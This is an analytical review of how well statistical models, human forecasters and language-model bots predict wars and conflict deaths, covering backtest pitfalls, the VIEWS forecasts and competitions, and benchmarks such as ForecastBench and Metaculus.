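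In a 2019 article in the same journal, Marcel Neunhoeffer and Sebastian Sternberg traced the apparent advantage to a misuse of cross-validation. In cross-validation, researchers divide the data into, say, ten parts, fit the model to nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until every part has served as the test. They can use the results to choose a model's settings or to estimate how accurate it will be on new data. Using the same results for both purposes inflates the estimate, because the chosen settings did well on those cases partly by chance. When Neunhoeffer and Sternberg applied the procedure correctly, they could not reproduce the original finding.

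Luck can greatly raise a model's test score when there are few wars to test it on. Suppose a researcher tests 20 versions of a model on the same 20 wars, and each version independently has an even chance of predicting any given war. The best version will predict about 14 of them on average. The researcher would then report 70% recall for a model that would be expected to predict only half of the next 20 wars. Testing the chosen version on a separate set of wars removes this error, but leaves fewer wars to learn from.

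The dispute removes one of the main pieces of evidence that flexible methods are much better at predicting conflict, though it doesn't prove them useless. Goldstone and colleagues had also tried neural networks, which are even more flexible, and found no substantial gain over their regression, although other researchers had reported one for wars between states. The 117 onsets may be too few for a complicated model to learn patterns that a simple one cannot.

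### The hard problem of onset

A model can score well across all countries and still miss every new war. Suppose that 40 of 200 countries had violence last year and 30 of those have it again this year, while violence also begins in two of the 160 peaceful countries. Predicting violence only in the 40 countries that had it last year gives 94% recall, 75% precision and an area under the ROC curve of 0.94, but misses both new conflicts. Anyone reading a high accuracy figure, for ICEWS or any other system, needs to know whether it combines continuing violence with new outbreaks.

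Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh use the term "hard problem" for forecasting violence in countries without a recent history of it. Past violence is the best predictor elsewhere, but it is of little use for distinguishing between countries that have all been at peace for ten years. In their tests, forecasts were much less accurate for such countries.

Using news text recovered part of the loss. A program grouped the words in a very large number of newspaper articles into topics by which words tended to appear together, then measured the share of each country's coverage on each topic. A random forest learned which shifts in coverage had come before violence. Coverage changes from month to month, while ethnic composition and terrain hardly change. Mueller and Rauh had found in earlier work that variables from causal studies mostly help identify which countries are at risk in general, and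 help little in predicting when violence is about to break out. Reporters also notice tensions before anyone dies. Even so, most news-based warnings for peaceful countries are false.

In a 2016 analysis, Mueller and Rauh favoured responding to forecasts of new civil wars over waiting until a war had started, even though onset is difficult to forecast. Responding to forecasts would take about five interventions for each war prevented, and waiting would reduce that to three. They thought the reduction too small to justify the delay, since prevention becomes much harder once fighting has begun. The calculation treats every correct warning as a successful prevention, so the real number of interventions per war prevented would be higher under both policies.

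### A model that worked best in its test decade

Even a leak-free backtest can be misleading if the relationship between the predictors and conflict changes over time (nonstationarity). The main measurement of this is in *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019), which applied the Task Force's model to other periods and found that its predictive power varied substantially. It was highest from 1995 to 2004, the decade Goldstone and colleagues used for their test, and relatively poor in more recent years.

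Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings that began in late 2010 did not account for the whole decline. The uprisings were an obvious possible cause because they broke out in autocracies, and the model treats full autocracy as the regime type with the lowest risk. But the researchers also found similar problems in a model of nonviolent uprisings and in one of armed conflict, so the weakness isn't limited to the Task Force's four variables.

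The way the researchers chose the variables probably explains some of the drop in the model's performance after its good decade, since any model tends to do worse on data its builders haven't seen. But it doesn't explain why the model did less well before 1995, because its builders had seen those years too. A change in what drives instability fits the weaker results in both periods better.

Goldstone and colleagues took the predictive strength of regime type as a reason to look for the roots of instability in political institutions more than in economics. But a relation that fades within a decade or so is poor support for a general theory, and Bowlsby and colleagues caution against treating forecasting success as proof of a theory.

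### Recent models tested against VIEWS

Two recent models have forecast numbers of deaths more accurately than VIEWS. Neither has been shown to be better at forecasting where new wars will begin.

*The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) presents ShapeFinder, a program that makes forecasts using only past deaths in Africa and the Middle East, recorded by month in the same small grid cells that VIEWS uses. The program first marks zones where at least two nearby cells had deaths in the past year. It treats the deaths in each zone as a shape in space and time, then searches the record since 1989 for similar shapes, even if they were larger, faster or facing another direction. Finally, it groups the events that followed those earlier cases and forecasts the average of the largest group.

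Schincariol tested ShapeFinder on four half-years in 2022 and 2023, after choosing its settings using data from 2021. ShapeFinder had a smaller error than VIEWS in over 62% of cells, though often by very little. It did better on the total deaths in a zone, where the typical VIEWS error was about twice as large. On the border between Kenya and Somalia in early 2023, seven cells had more than seven deaths. VIEWS predicted 19 such cells and ShapeFinder predicted eight.

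Most of the improvement came from zones where VIEWS predicted too many deaths, especially where violence was falling. Where deaths more than tripled, both models predicted too few, by similar amounts. ShapeFinder thus seems better mainly at detecting when a war is winding down. That would help an aid agency decide when people can return home, but is little use to an official watching for escalation.

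Outside the active zones, ShapeFinder always forecasts zero, so it can predict that fighting will reach a quiet cell within a zone but not that a war will start elsewhere. In tests going back to 2013, about 10% of deaths and 25% of cells with deaths lay outside the zones. It could not have forecast the war that began in Ethiopia's Tigray region in late 2020, for example. Yet its error outside the zones was no worse than that of VIEWS. Onsets are rare and usually small, so never predicting one adds very little to a model's error. Schincariol suggests scoring models separately outside the zones and giving heavy credit for each onset correctly predicted.

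*Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (Iacus, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a small neural network that draws on more than 100 predictors, including past deaths, nearby violence, drought and population. The researchers took several precautions to keep later information out of the forecasts, such as using only predictors available at the forecast date and rescaling them with past values alone. They tested the model on August 2024 to July 2025 and measured its accuracy by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error. For country-level forecasts one month ahead, they reported an error of 105 deaths, compared with 282 for VIEWS. Twelve months ahead, the errors were 278 and 505.

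Squaring the errors makes the largest wars dominate the score. Ukraine averaged about 4,760 deaths a month in the test year, so a forecast that was off by 10% there would by itself produce an error of 34 across the 191 countries. Completely missing a new war that killed 100 people in a month would raise DynAttn's one-month error only from 104.97 to 105.22.

Part of the gap may also arise because the models were forecasting different things. DynAttn's target includes deaths in fighting between non-state groups and in attacks on civilians, while the VIEWS forecasts that Schincariol used cover only conflicts involving a state. If Iacus and colleagues used the same kind of VIEWS forecasts, VIEWS would look worse in places such as Mexico, where violence killed over 10,000 people in the test year.

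The results for small grid cells give a rare view of how the models handled a sudden escalation. DynAttn had clearly lower errors than VIEWS in most months, but in the sixth and seventh months their errors were almost identical, at about 27 and 50. Across 13,110 cells, errors of that size would result if both models had missed about 3,100 deaths in a single cell in the sixth month and 5,700 in the seventh. The total, roughly 8,800, is close to the 8,814 deaths in the year's deadliest cell, on the border between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda. The researchers don't draw this conclusion, but the figures strongly suggest that neither model predicted the surge there, although eastern Congo had been at war for years.

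DynAttn's design gives little reason to expect better results on conflict onset. The researchers fit a separate model to each country, so the model for a peaceful country cannot learn from wars that began elsewhere. For a large group of countries, including Timor-Leste and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, the program found hardly any useful predictors. For many of the most violent countries, including Sudan and Russia, it relied mainly on recent deaths. DynAttn also estimates the probability that a country will have at least 25 deaths in a month, which is closer to what a mediator needs. The paper maps these probabilities but tests the accuracy of only the death-count forecasts.

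### How many wars a test needs

Backtests are useful for exposing weak models. If a model can't beat a forecast of "the same as last year" on past data, there is no point in giving it to officials. A backtest can also compare two models on the same cases, or show which kinds of war a model misses, as Schincariol's did.

Comparisons with VIEWS still need some caution, because only VIEWS made its forecasts before the events. Researchers who know how a test year turned out can keep adjusting a model until it outperforms VIEWS, even without meaning to, and they have little reason to publish the versions that did not. Past data also contain no cases in which officials acted on the new model's warnings.

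The small number of onsets limits how precisely any method can measure a model's recall. The Task Force's model predicted 18 of 21 onsets, which is compatible with a true recall of anywhere from about 65% to 95%. A researcher would need about 42 onsets to reliably distinguish a model with 80% recall from one with 60%. At the rate of 1995 to 2004, collecting that many would take 20 years, and the Task Force's model had lost much of its predictive power in less time than that.

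## Forecasts published in advance and checked against events

Forecasters record a live forecast before anyone knows the outcome, so later events can't leak into it as they can into a backtest. If they publish it with a date, they can't drop it when it turns out badly. A live forecast also tests whether conflict still follows the patterns in the training data, while a backtest can only simulate that test.

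The main drawback of live forecasting is that it is slow, since a year of forecasts covers only a handful of new wars. Forecasters can also choose a flattering scoring rule after they see the results. To prevent this in the 2023/24 VIEWS challenge, Hegre and colleagues posted descriptions of the models and the scoring rule in July 2024, just as the year to be forecast began. They compared the document to a pre-analysis plan, in which some researchers state their methods before an experiment.

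### Nine years of civil war forecasts

In 2011, researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) published forecasts of the probability of civil war in every country for every year to 2050, using a model they had built in 2009. *Can We Predict Civil War?* (Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk, 2021) compared the forecasts for 2010 to 2018 with what happened.

The model estimated the yearly chance that a war would start, continue or end, based on a country's poverty, education, population, ethnic composition and past conflicts. The researchers then applied these chances year after year, using projections of the background factors. For example, if a peaceful country has a 2% chance of war starting each year, and a war has an 80% chance of continuing into the next year, the forecast probability of war is 2% in the first year, 3.6% in the second and 4.8% in the third, and it levels off at about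 9%. The forecast never jumps in the year a war breaks out, because nothing in the calculation distinguishes that year from the years around it.

Nygård and colleagues found that the model separated countries that had civil wars from those that never did, but often could not tell when a war would start. If a probability of at least 50% counts as a warning, the forecasts caught 30% of the wars, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. With a cut-off of 30%, they caught nearly 70%, with a false-positive rate of 3.5%. If 15% of country-years had a war, to take an illustrative figure, nearly four in five of the warnings at the lower cut-off would have been right, compared with one in 14 for the Political Instability Task Force's model. Most of that gap arises because the PRIO figures include wars already under way in 2009.

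The forecasts caught some new violence, including the conflict in Burkina Faso, and most of the small conflicts that later passed 1,000 deaths in a year. They missed the wars that began in Libya and Syria in 2011. The model had no variable for political upheaval, so the Arab uprisings could not affect its forecasts. Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk (2021) also report in *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* that the model did worse on low-level conflict than on major conflict and missed some broader regional shifts.

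One success that Nygård and colleagues credit to the model, predicting the end of the conflict in Sri Lanka, is less impressive than it sounds. The Sri Lankan army defeated the Tamil Tigers in May 2009, the year the team built the model, and the forecasts were not published until after 2010 had ended.

The model forecast about a 10% chance of civil war in the United States in each year. The absence of such a war is only weak evidence against the forecast, because when a well-calibrated forecast is 10%, no war should occur nine times out of ten. To test whether 10% was too high, a researcher would have to count how many of all the country-years with forecasts near 10% had civil wars.

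### How VIEWS produces a monthly forecast

VIEWS works on a much faster cycle. UCDP releases its record of each month's deaths in the following month (PRIO, 2024). VIEWS adds up the deaths by country and, in Africa and the Middle East, by grid cell. It combines these totals with other data, including ACLED's event data, infant mortality, school enrolment and women's political empowerment (PRIO, *VIEWS-PIN*, 2026). Several models then estimate the deaths in future months, and VIEWS publishes a single forecast that combines their estimates.

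Many forecasters train a separate model for each number of months ahead. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, describe doing this for their entry to the 2023/24 challenge. To forecast December 2018 from data ending in October 2017, they needed a model for forecasting 14 months ahead. They trained it on earlier pairs of months that were 14 months apart. The last usable pair was August 2016 and October 2017, because the data ended there.

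Live forecasters also have to work with late data. The challenge's live year began in July 2024, but entrants had data only up to April, so a crisis that began in May could not affect their forecasts.

In December 2025, PRIO (2025) published VIEWS's forecast of battle-related deaths in 2026:

| | Recorded in 2025 to date | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 59,600 | 28,300 |
| Palestine/Israel | 14,000 | 7,700 |
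| Sudan | 7,200 | 4,300 |

The forecasts average many possible outcomes, including peace, so it makes sense that they are lower than the current toll, but the figure for Ukraine still looks too low. At the 2025 rate, another full year of war would kill about 70,000 people. If the war either stopped on 1 January or continued unchanged, a forecast of 28,300 would imply a 60% chance that it stopped. PRIO acknowledges that VIEWS's forecasts tend to be conservative. The forecast for Sudan had more than doubled in a month as the fighting there worsened, which suggests that VIEWS reacts strongly to recent events.

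PRIO also reports that VIEWS identified six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven of the ten in 2024. Wars on this scale often last for years, so the obvious baseline is the previous year's ten deadliest countries, but PRIO doesn't compare the forecasts with it. PRIO says it seldom learns how governments use the forecasts.

### Two competitions

The VIEWS team has twice invited other researchers to compete at forecasting. The first competition drew 15 teams, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. Entrants used data up to August 2020 to forecast how deaths in African conflicts involving a state would change in each month from October 2020 to March 2021. The organisers scored the forecasts on squared error and on a second measure that also penalised errors in the direction of change.

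In the forecasts for October, all nine country-level models beat the VIEWS benchmark model, but on the direction measure they all scored worse than a forecast of no change anywhere. At the level of grid cells, a few entries beat the no-change forecast. War broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November, and sharp changes in Ethiopia, Mali and Mozambique then dominated the country scores. Hegre and colleagues later wrote that even very sophisticated models tend to miss outbreaks of conflict in previously peaceful places.

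In the competition, backtests were a useful guide to live performance, with some exceptions. The models that did best on data for 2017 to 2019 mostly did well in the live months too. But the VIEWS benchmark did much worse live, and one grid-cell model that had done poorly in the backtests was among the best live performers.

The 2023/24 challenge asked for probability distributions instead of single numbers. Thirteen teams submitted 24 contributions. For each country or cell, a team could supply up to 1,000 possible death tolls for each month from July 2024 to June 2025, with likelier tolls appearing more often. The main score was the CRPS, on which lower is better. Hegre and colleagues also scored four very simple rules on country data for 2018 to 2023:

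| Rule | Forecast for each month | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| All zero | No deaths anywhere | 56.84 |
| Last month | The country's latest known monthly toll, with some random spread | 158.16 |
| Conflictology | The country's tolls from the past 12 months, each equally likely | 49.36 |
| World history | Random draws from all countries over the past 20 years | 56.17 |

The "last month" rule has a very poor average because of one year, 2023. Its forecast for every month of that year repeated the figures for October 2022, the latest month available. The rule's squared error on grid cells implies that one cell, almost certainly in Ethiopia, had around 120,000 recorded deaths that month, a figure that probably combines many deaths that coders could not date or locate exactly. Without 2023, the rule would average 54.0, better than the 57.5 for "all zero".

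In February 2025, more than halfway through the live year, PRIO reported that Conflictology, a rule simple enough to apply with a spreadsheet, was ahead of every entry in the rankings for both countries and grid cells. The closest country-level entries were a Markov model by Randahl and Vegelius, which estimates how countries move between states of conflict, and a regression model by Brandt.

Mittermaier and colleagues report that their models finished first among all contributions at grid-cell level in the live evaluation. Conflictology was a benchmark, not a contribution, so this doesn't establish that the models overtook it. At country level, the order may also have changed after February. PRIO's report on 2025 mentions a closing event for the challenge but no winners.

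Entrants could fairly object that the organisers added Conflictology only after the challenge had begun, and so did not use it for official scoring. But its lead in the live rankings also shows a problem with the score, because Conflictology can never warn of a war in a country at peace. If a country has had no deaths for 12 months, it forecasts zero deaths with complete certainty.

It could still lead because most deaths occur in wars already under way. In the 12 months from August 2024, Iacus and colleagues counted at least one death from organised violence in 77 countries, but more than 10,000 in only six: Ukraine, Israel (including Palestine), the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Sudan, Russia and Mexico.

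The CRPS also gives very little credit for a small but correct warning. Suppose a model gives a peaceful country a 1% chance of 100 deaths next month, and 100 people die. The model scores 98, only slightly better than the 100 for a forecast of certain peace. Yet an official might have found that 1% very useful if the usual risk was one in 10,000.

Mittermaier and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in their tests on data from 2018 to 2023. Their global model, which used a single set of models for the whole region, beat the best simple benchmark by about 10% in 2018 but by only 0.3% in 2022. The correlation between the model's yearly CRPS and the number of deaths was 0.99998, so the score depended almost entirely on how violent the year was. The researchers then added errors of different sizes to simulated forecasts and concluded that small differences in the score probably reflected sizeable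 differences in quality.

They also ranked the models country by country. Their models clearly beat the benchmarks in places with violence, but were at a disadvantage in peaceful ones because they always assigned some probability to deaths. An official looking for early warnings would probably accept that disadvantage. The models still had serious misses. In one grid cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, many people died after the models had put the chance of any deaths below 1%. Like earlier systems, they were better at predicting where people would die than when.

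### CAST and the Early Warning Project

Other public systems forecast different things, so their results aren't directly comparable with those of VIEWS. *CAST Report June 2025* (Billing, 2025) describes the ACLED Conflict Alert System (CAST), which forecasts organised political violence up to six months ahead, with separate figures for battles, for explosions and other remote violence, and for attacks on civilians. ACLED (2025) forecast 15,074 events worldwide for June 2025.

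A worldwide total is easy to check, but it is a weak test of a warning system because a new war with 50 recorded events in its first month would change the total by only 0.3%. A better test would compare CAST's error in each province with the error from using the previous month's count as the forecast, with separate results for provinces where violence rose sharply.

The Early Warning Project, a joint programme of the US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, ranks countries by their risk of a new mass killing of civilians. War and mass killing can each occur without the other, so a good record of forecasting one is only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting the other. New mass killings are also rarer than new conflicts, so it takes even longer to build a live record that could distinguish a good ranking from a lucky one.

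### Before five recent wars

A forecaster can score well on average and still fail in the cases that matter most to diplomats, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the war in Sudan from April 2023, the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, the clash between India and Pakistan in May 2025 and the Iran war of 2026.

All of these began where there had already been fighting. Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed forces in the Donbas since 2014, for example, and Israel and Iran had exchanged strikes in 2025. A forecast of "armed conflict in Ukraine in 2022" would therefore have been correct without giving any warning of the invasion. A useful forecast had to predict a sharp escalation.

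Simple rules based on past deaths did badly at forecasting conflict deaths in 2022. On country data for that year, Conflictology, one such rule, scored 124.00, slightly worse than the 120.97 for a forecast of no deaths anywhere. Most of the largest errors in the no-deaths forecast were for Ukraine and Ethiopia. VIEWS's grid forecasts covered only Africa and the Middle East, so they could not have shown where in Ukraine an attack was likely.

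The VIEWS forecasts did cover Sudan and Israel. For Schincariol's comparison with ShapeFinder, the forecasts for April 2023 used data up to December 2022, and those for October 2023 used data up to June. Schincariol scored the forecasts over whole half-years, so the scores don't show what VIEWS forecast for either war. PRIO's count of six correct countries out of ten for 2023 doesn't show this either, because PRIO doesn't name the four that VIEWS missed.

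The India–Pakistan clash of May 2025 fell within the challenge's live year. Almost a year earlier, the country-level teams had submitted probability distributions for the number of deaths in each country that month. But the target combined deaths from all fighting that involved a government, and both governments were also fighting insurgents, so even a perfect forecast would not have shown that the two states were about to attack each other.

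In December 2025, a few months before the Iran war, VIEWS listed the ten countries with the highest expected death tolls in 2026. Iran was not among them. The tenth country, Burkina Faso, had a forecast of 1,200 deaths, so Iran's forecast was no more than about 1,200. Anyone using the list to find the next big war would have looked at other countries. But these forecasts are averages, and a low average can include a small chance of a large war. A 4% chance of a war with 25,000 deaths, and otherwise none, gives an average of 1,000. To judge the forecast properly, a reader would also need the probability of a large war in Iran.

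### The Rhombus claim

Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley contractor, claims to have used generative AI to predict the full-scale invasion of Ukraine "with 80% certainty" four months in advance, according to Bajak (2024) in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*. The client was an unnamed part of the US government. The company's system draws on more than 5,000 streams of public data, including news and satellite images.

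This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and Bajak's article doesn't include the forecast. To test the claim, an outsider would first need a dated copy of the forecast with the exact question and deadline. An 80% chance that Russia would launch a full-scale invasion by March 2022 is a much stronger claim than an 80% chance that it would use more force against Ukraine at some point.

The company's other forecasts matter just as much. If it had given an 80% chance to ten invasions and only this one had happened, its Brier score would be 0.58, far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Its forecasts from spring 2021 would be especially informative, because Russia massed troops near Ukraine then and did not invade. It would take about 16 separate forecasts of 80% to tell with reasonable confidence whether a company is right 80% of the time or half the time.

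The client would also want to know whether the forecast added anything. Four months before the invasion, in late October 2021, US intelligence agencies were themselves becoming alarmed about Russia's plans. If the system mostly picked up public reports of the same troop movements, it may have been right without giving the government earlier warning than it already had.

### When several systems agree

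An official who distrusts one system might look for confirmation from others. Rød and colleagues compared conflict early-warning systems and found significant overlap in the countries the systems rated most at risk. This overlap is more reassuring if the systems make their mistakes independently.

In the earlier example, where the model has 80% recall and 80% specificity and the base rate of war is 1%, a warning means about a 4% chance of war. If a second model with the same accuracy also gives a warning, and its errors are independent of the first model's, the chance rises to 14%. A warning from a third such model raises it to 39%. But if all three models always make the same mistakes, the second and third warnings add no information, and the chance stays at 4%.

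Real systems fall between these extremes, and their errors probably overlap a lot. VIEWS uses ACLED's data as an input, so it is not fully independent of CAST. Mittermaier and colleagues point out that past conflict is often the only detailed information that changes from month to month, so it has an outsized influence on forecasts. If reporters can't reach a region where violence is growing, several systems may miss the danger together. The same problem affects a forecasting challenge that Canada's defence department launched in 2024, because all ten teams received their training data from VIEWS.

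Agreement between systems that share data can still be informative. Two systems can both rank Sudan as high-risk because it really is dangerous, and even a crude model would get that right. In the first VIEWS competition, the country-level models with the most unusual forecasts tended to be among the least accurate. A weighted average of all the entries was still more accurate than most of them, though not the best, so the models' errors must have partly cancelled out.

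A fairer test of agreement between forecasting systems would leave out countries where fighting is already under way. Researchers could then check whether war followed more often when several systems gave a warning than when only one did. They would need archived forecasts that cover the same countries, periods and kinds of violence. Rød and colleagues called for better access to data and code, which would let outsiders see how much the systems rely on the same information.

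## Forecasting contests among experts, crowds and language models

Researchers can score forecasts from people and language models the same way they score forecasts from statistical models. They have scored human forecasts since the 1980s, and those results are the standard for judging machines.

### The human standard

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, traces this research to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who noticed in the 1980s that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Over about two decades, Tetlock collected some 82,000 forecasts from 284 experts and published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*. As a group, the experts did worse than simple rules that extrapolated from the recent past. The better experts drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily, according to fp21's *How to Predict the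 Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of more than 100 books and articles.

fp21 also reports that working professionals forecast better than undergraduates, but that a doctorate, further years of experience or expertise in the region made no difference. Access to classified information didn't help either. That doesn't make secrets useless, because organisers tend to pick questions that outsiders can research. Classified information might help much more when the answer depends on a rival's hidden plans.

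The largest test of forecasting by ordinary people began in 2010, when the US intelligence research agency IARPA set up a tournament. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) analysed 694,442 forecasts that 9,480 people made for the project on 303 yes-or-no questions, such as whether Serbia would become an official candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. The project trained its forecasters, put them in teams and identified the most accurate, now known as superforecasters. Training alone had a modest effect. In one study that fp21 cites, forecasters were 36% more accurate than random guessing without training and 41% more accurate than random guessing with an hour of it.

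The project also gained accuracy from the way it combined forecasts. In the version Martin used, the program keeps the most recent 72% of forecasts on a question and gives more weight to people who have been accurate before and who update often. Someone at the bottom on both measures gets 1% of the weight of someone at the top on both. The program then pushes the weighted average p away from 50%:

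adjusted p = p^1.5 / [p^1.5 + (1 − p)^1.5]

This adjustment raises an average forecast of 70% to 78%, and one of 90% to 96%. A plain average is too cautious because each forecaster has only part of the evidence and so stays closer to 50% than someone with all of it would.

The combined forecast had an area under the ROC curve of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. That figure is not comparable with the areas for models that forecast war a year ahead, because Martin scored the crowd each time anyone submitted a forecast. Popular questions therefore counted many times, and some forecasts came a day before the question closed. Martin also notes that the project was more accurate than professional intelligence analysts with classified access. It was more accurate because of selection, training, teamwork and the formula together, so a typical volunteer may well have been worse than a typical analyst.

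Intelligence analysts have a good record on their own questions. In 2014, David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports and found very good discrimination and calibration. The analysts' main error was underconfidence, and a statistical adjustment much like the one above removed much of it. But analysts largely choose what to predict in such reports, so the reports may leave out the questions they found hardest.

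### How a forecasting bot works

A forecasting bot is a program that takes a language model through the steps a careful human forecaster would follow. If the question is whether a ceasefire will last until the end of the month, the program first has the model break this into smaller questions, such as how long earlier ceasefires in the same war lasted, and write search queries for each. It fetches articles and discards those that are old or irrelevant. Several models, or several runs of one model, then read the rest and each give a probability, perhaps 55%, 60%, 70% and 90%. The program might take the median, 65%. If 75% of the events it previously forecast at 65% happened, it can raise the figure to 75%.

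The bot from the company Cassi AI works broadly like this, except that another language model reads the separate lines of reasoning and chooses the final forecast, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) lists similar methods among winning bots: using several research sources, combining several forecasts, calibrating the result, and capping extreme probabilities.

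It is still unclear which of these steps matter most. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that eleven bots running the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search tools scored about the same. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best?* examined 33 features of about 42 bots, as described by the bots' makers. With that many features, one or two useless ones would look important by chance at the usual 5% significance level. The analysts corrected for this but still treat the results as ideas to test.

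Bots can also all make the same error, as early-warning systems can. If four runs of one model are given the same false report, they will probably all be wrong in the same direction.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has run contests between bots and a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") since 2024. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and the Pros answered 99 of them. To score the bots, Metaculus takes the natural logarithm of the probability each side gave to the actual outcome, subtracts the Pros' figure from the bots', and multiplies the result by 100. If the bots gave the outcome 50% and the Pros gave it 61%, the bots score about −20.

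Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these averages for a team of the ten best bots:

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

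The summer result is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in about 93% of contests. But the margin of error implied by the figures is roughly six points either way, so the Pros could still have been ahead by about a third of their mid-2025 lead, or the bots could have been ahead by nearly as much.

The tie also applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so an official who chose a bot without knowing its record could expect much worse results than the headline figure suggests. Four individual Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

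Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026) reported that AI systems had taken the top two places, the first time an AI had won the Cup. In late August a bot was already first and a person second, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with a forecasting company whose bot came third in the spring Cup, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

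Cup standings depend partly on how many questions a forecaster answers. In the summer 2025 Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. It also came 37th among the 51 forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Everyone who beat it was therefore in that group, and most of those it beat had skipped at least a quarter of the questions. A program can keep forecasting without losing interest or taking time off. That would also help in a foreign ministry, but it is different from better judgment on a given question.

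### ForecastBench and the price problem

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with superforecasters. It takes "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and generates "dataset" questions from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and ACLED's conflict data. In October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.102, which was 0.017 worse than the superforecasters, according to the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The researchers expected the models to match the superforecasters in November 2026.

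Language models have probably already caught up with superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On market questions, Cassi's bot ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. Language models had caught up on dataset questions in May, which is less surprising because answering those mostly involves looking up a lot of data and working out base rates.

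The comparison is indirect because the Institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, and the newest bots have answered none of the same questions. The researchers therefore adjust the scores for each question's estimated difficulty. A small error in that adjustment could create or hide a gap of 0.017. The researchers acknowledge that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and they planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

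A more awkward objection is that bots can see the market's price on the market questions. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price they had been given, and none reliably beat it. Cassi's bot and the superforecasters' median came closest. They may therefore have scored about the same on these questions mainly because both stayed near a good price. A foreign ministry asking about an obscure border dispute would usually have no market price to start from.

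Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes a related complaint, that bots tied to market prices will follow the market whenever it overreacts to news. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the dispute. It reports that language models have not matched superforecasters in its client work, though the sample is small. It also cites the Pros' large lead on Metaculus, but that lead had disappeared by 2026.

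### When the training data contain the answer

Live contests are slow, so many researchers test language models on past events instead. Leakage is a worse problem in these tests than in statistical backtests. A model trained on text up to 2025 has thousands of articles about Russia's invasion of Ukraine in its training data. If a researcher asks it to forecast, as of January 2022, whether Russia will invade, it can draw the answer from those articles.

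Even partial recall of past outcomes can greatly improve a model's score. Suppose three of ten past crises led to war. A model with no information about the outcomes that gives each crisis a 30% chance of war has a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. If partial recall moves its forecasts to 60% for the three wars and 20% for the rest, its score falls to 0.076. None of these forecasts is extreme enough to suggest recall, so a reader would attribute them to good judgment.

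Telling a language model to ignore anything it learned after a given date, such as January 2022, did not reliably reproduce real ignorance in tests cited by Li, Li and Zhou (2026) in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*. What the model learned about the invasion is spread through the same parameters that determine which evidence it mentions and how much weight it gives to a troop movement or a diplomatic denial, so an instruction cannot block that knowledge separately. The model can avoid mentioning the invasion and still produce an estimate shaped by knowing about it. People have the same trouble judging past decisions without hindsight.

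Search tools can also leak later information, since a news site may update an old article without changing its date. Live forecasts, made before the outcome is known, are the most dependable protection. ForecastBench uses them, and Epoch AI concludes that the benchmark has no risk of contamination from training data.

### Language models on conflict questions

High contest scores are weak evidence of skill at forecasting conflict. ForecastBench's July announcement, for example, doesn't report scores on questions drawn from ACLED's conflict data separately from scores on questions about share prices or Wikipedia. Studies that isolate conflict have found much weaker performance, but most of them used small models or models from 2024.

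Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on 660 monthly cases from 22 countries. The models had to say whether deaths over 30 days would exceed 130% of the recent level, which happened in 132 cases. At first they received only the country's name and the dates. In a second test they also received three months of ACLED event counts. The measure was F1, which combines precision and recall and is highest when both are high:

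| Forecaster | Input | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Escalation" every time | none | 0.333 |
| Logistic regression | 11 measures of recent violence, no country name | 0.402 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | country and dates | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | country and dates | 0.333 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | the same, plus event counts | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o | the same, plus event counts | 0.168 |

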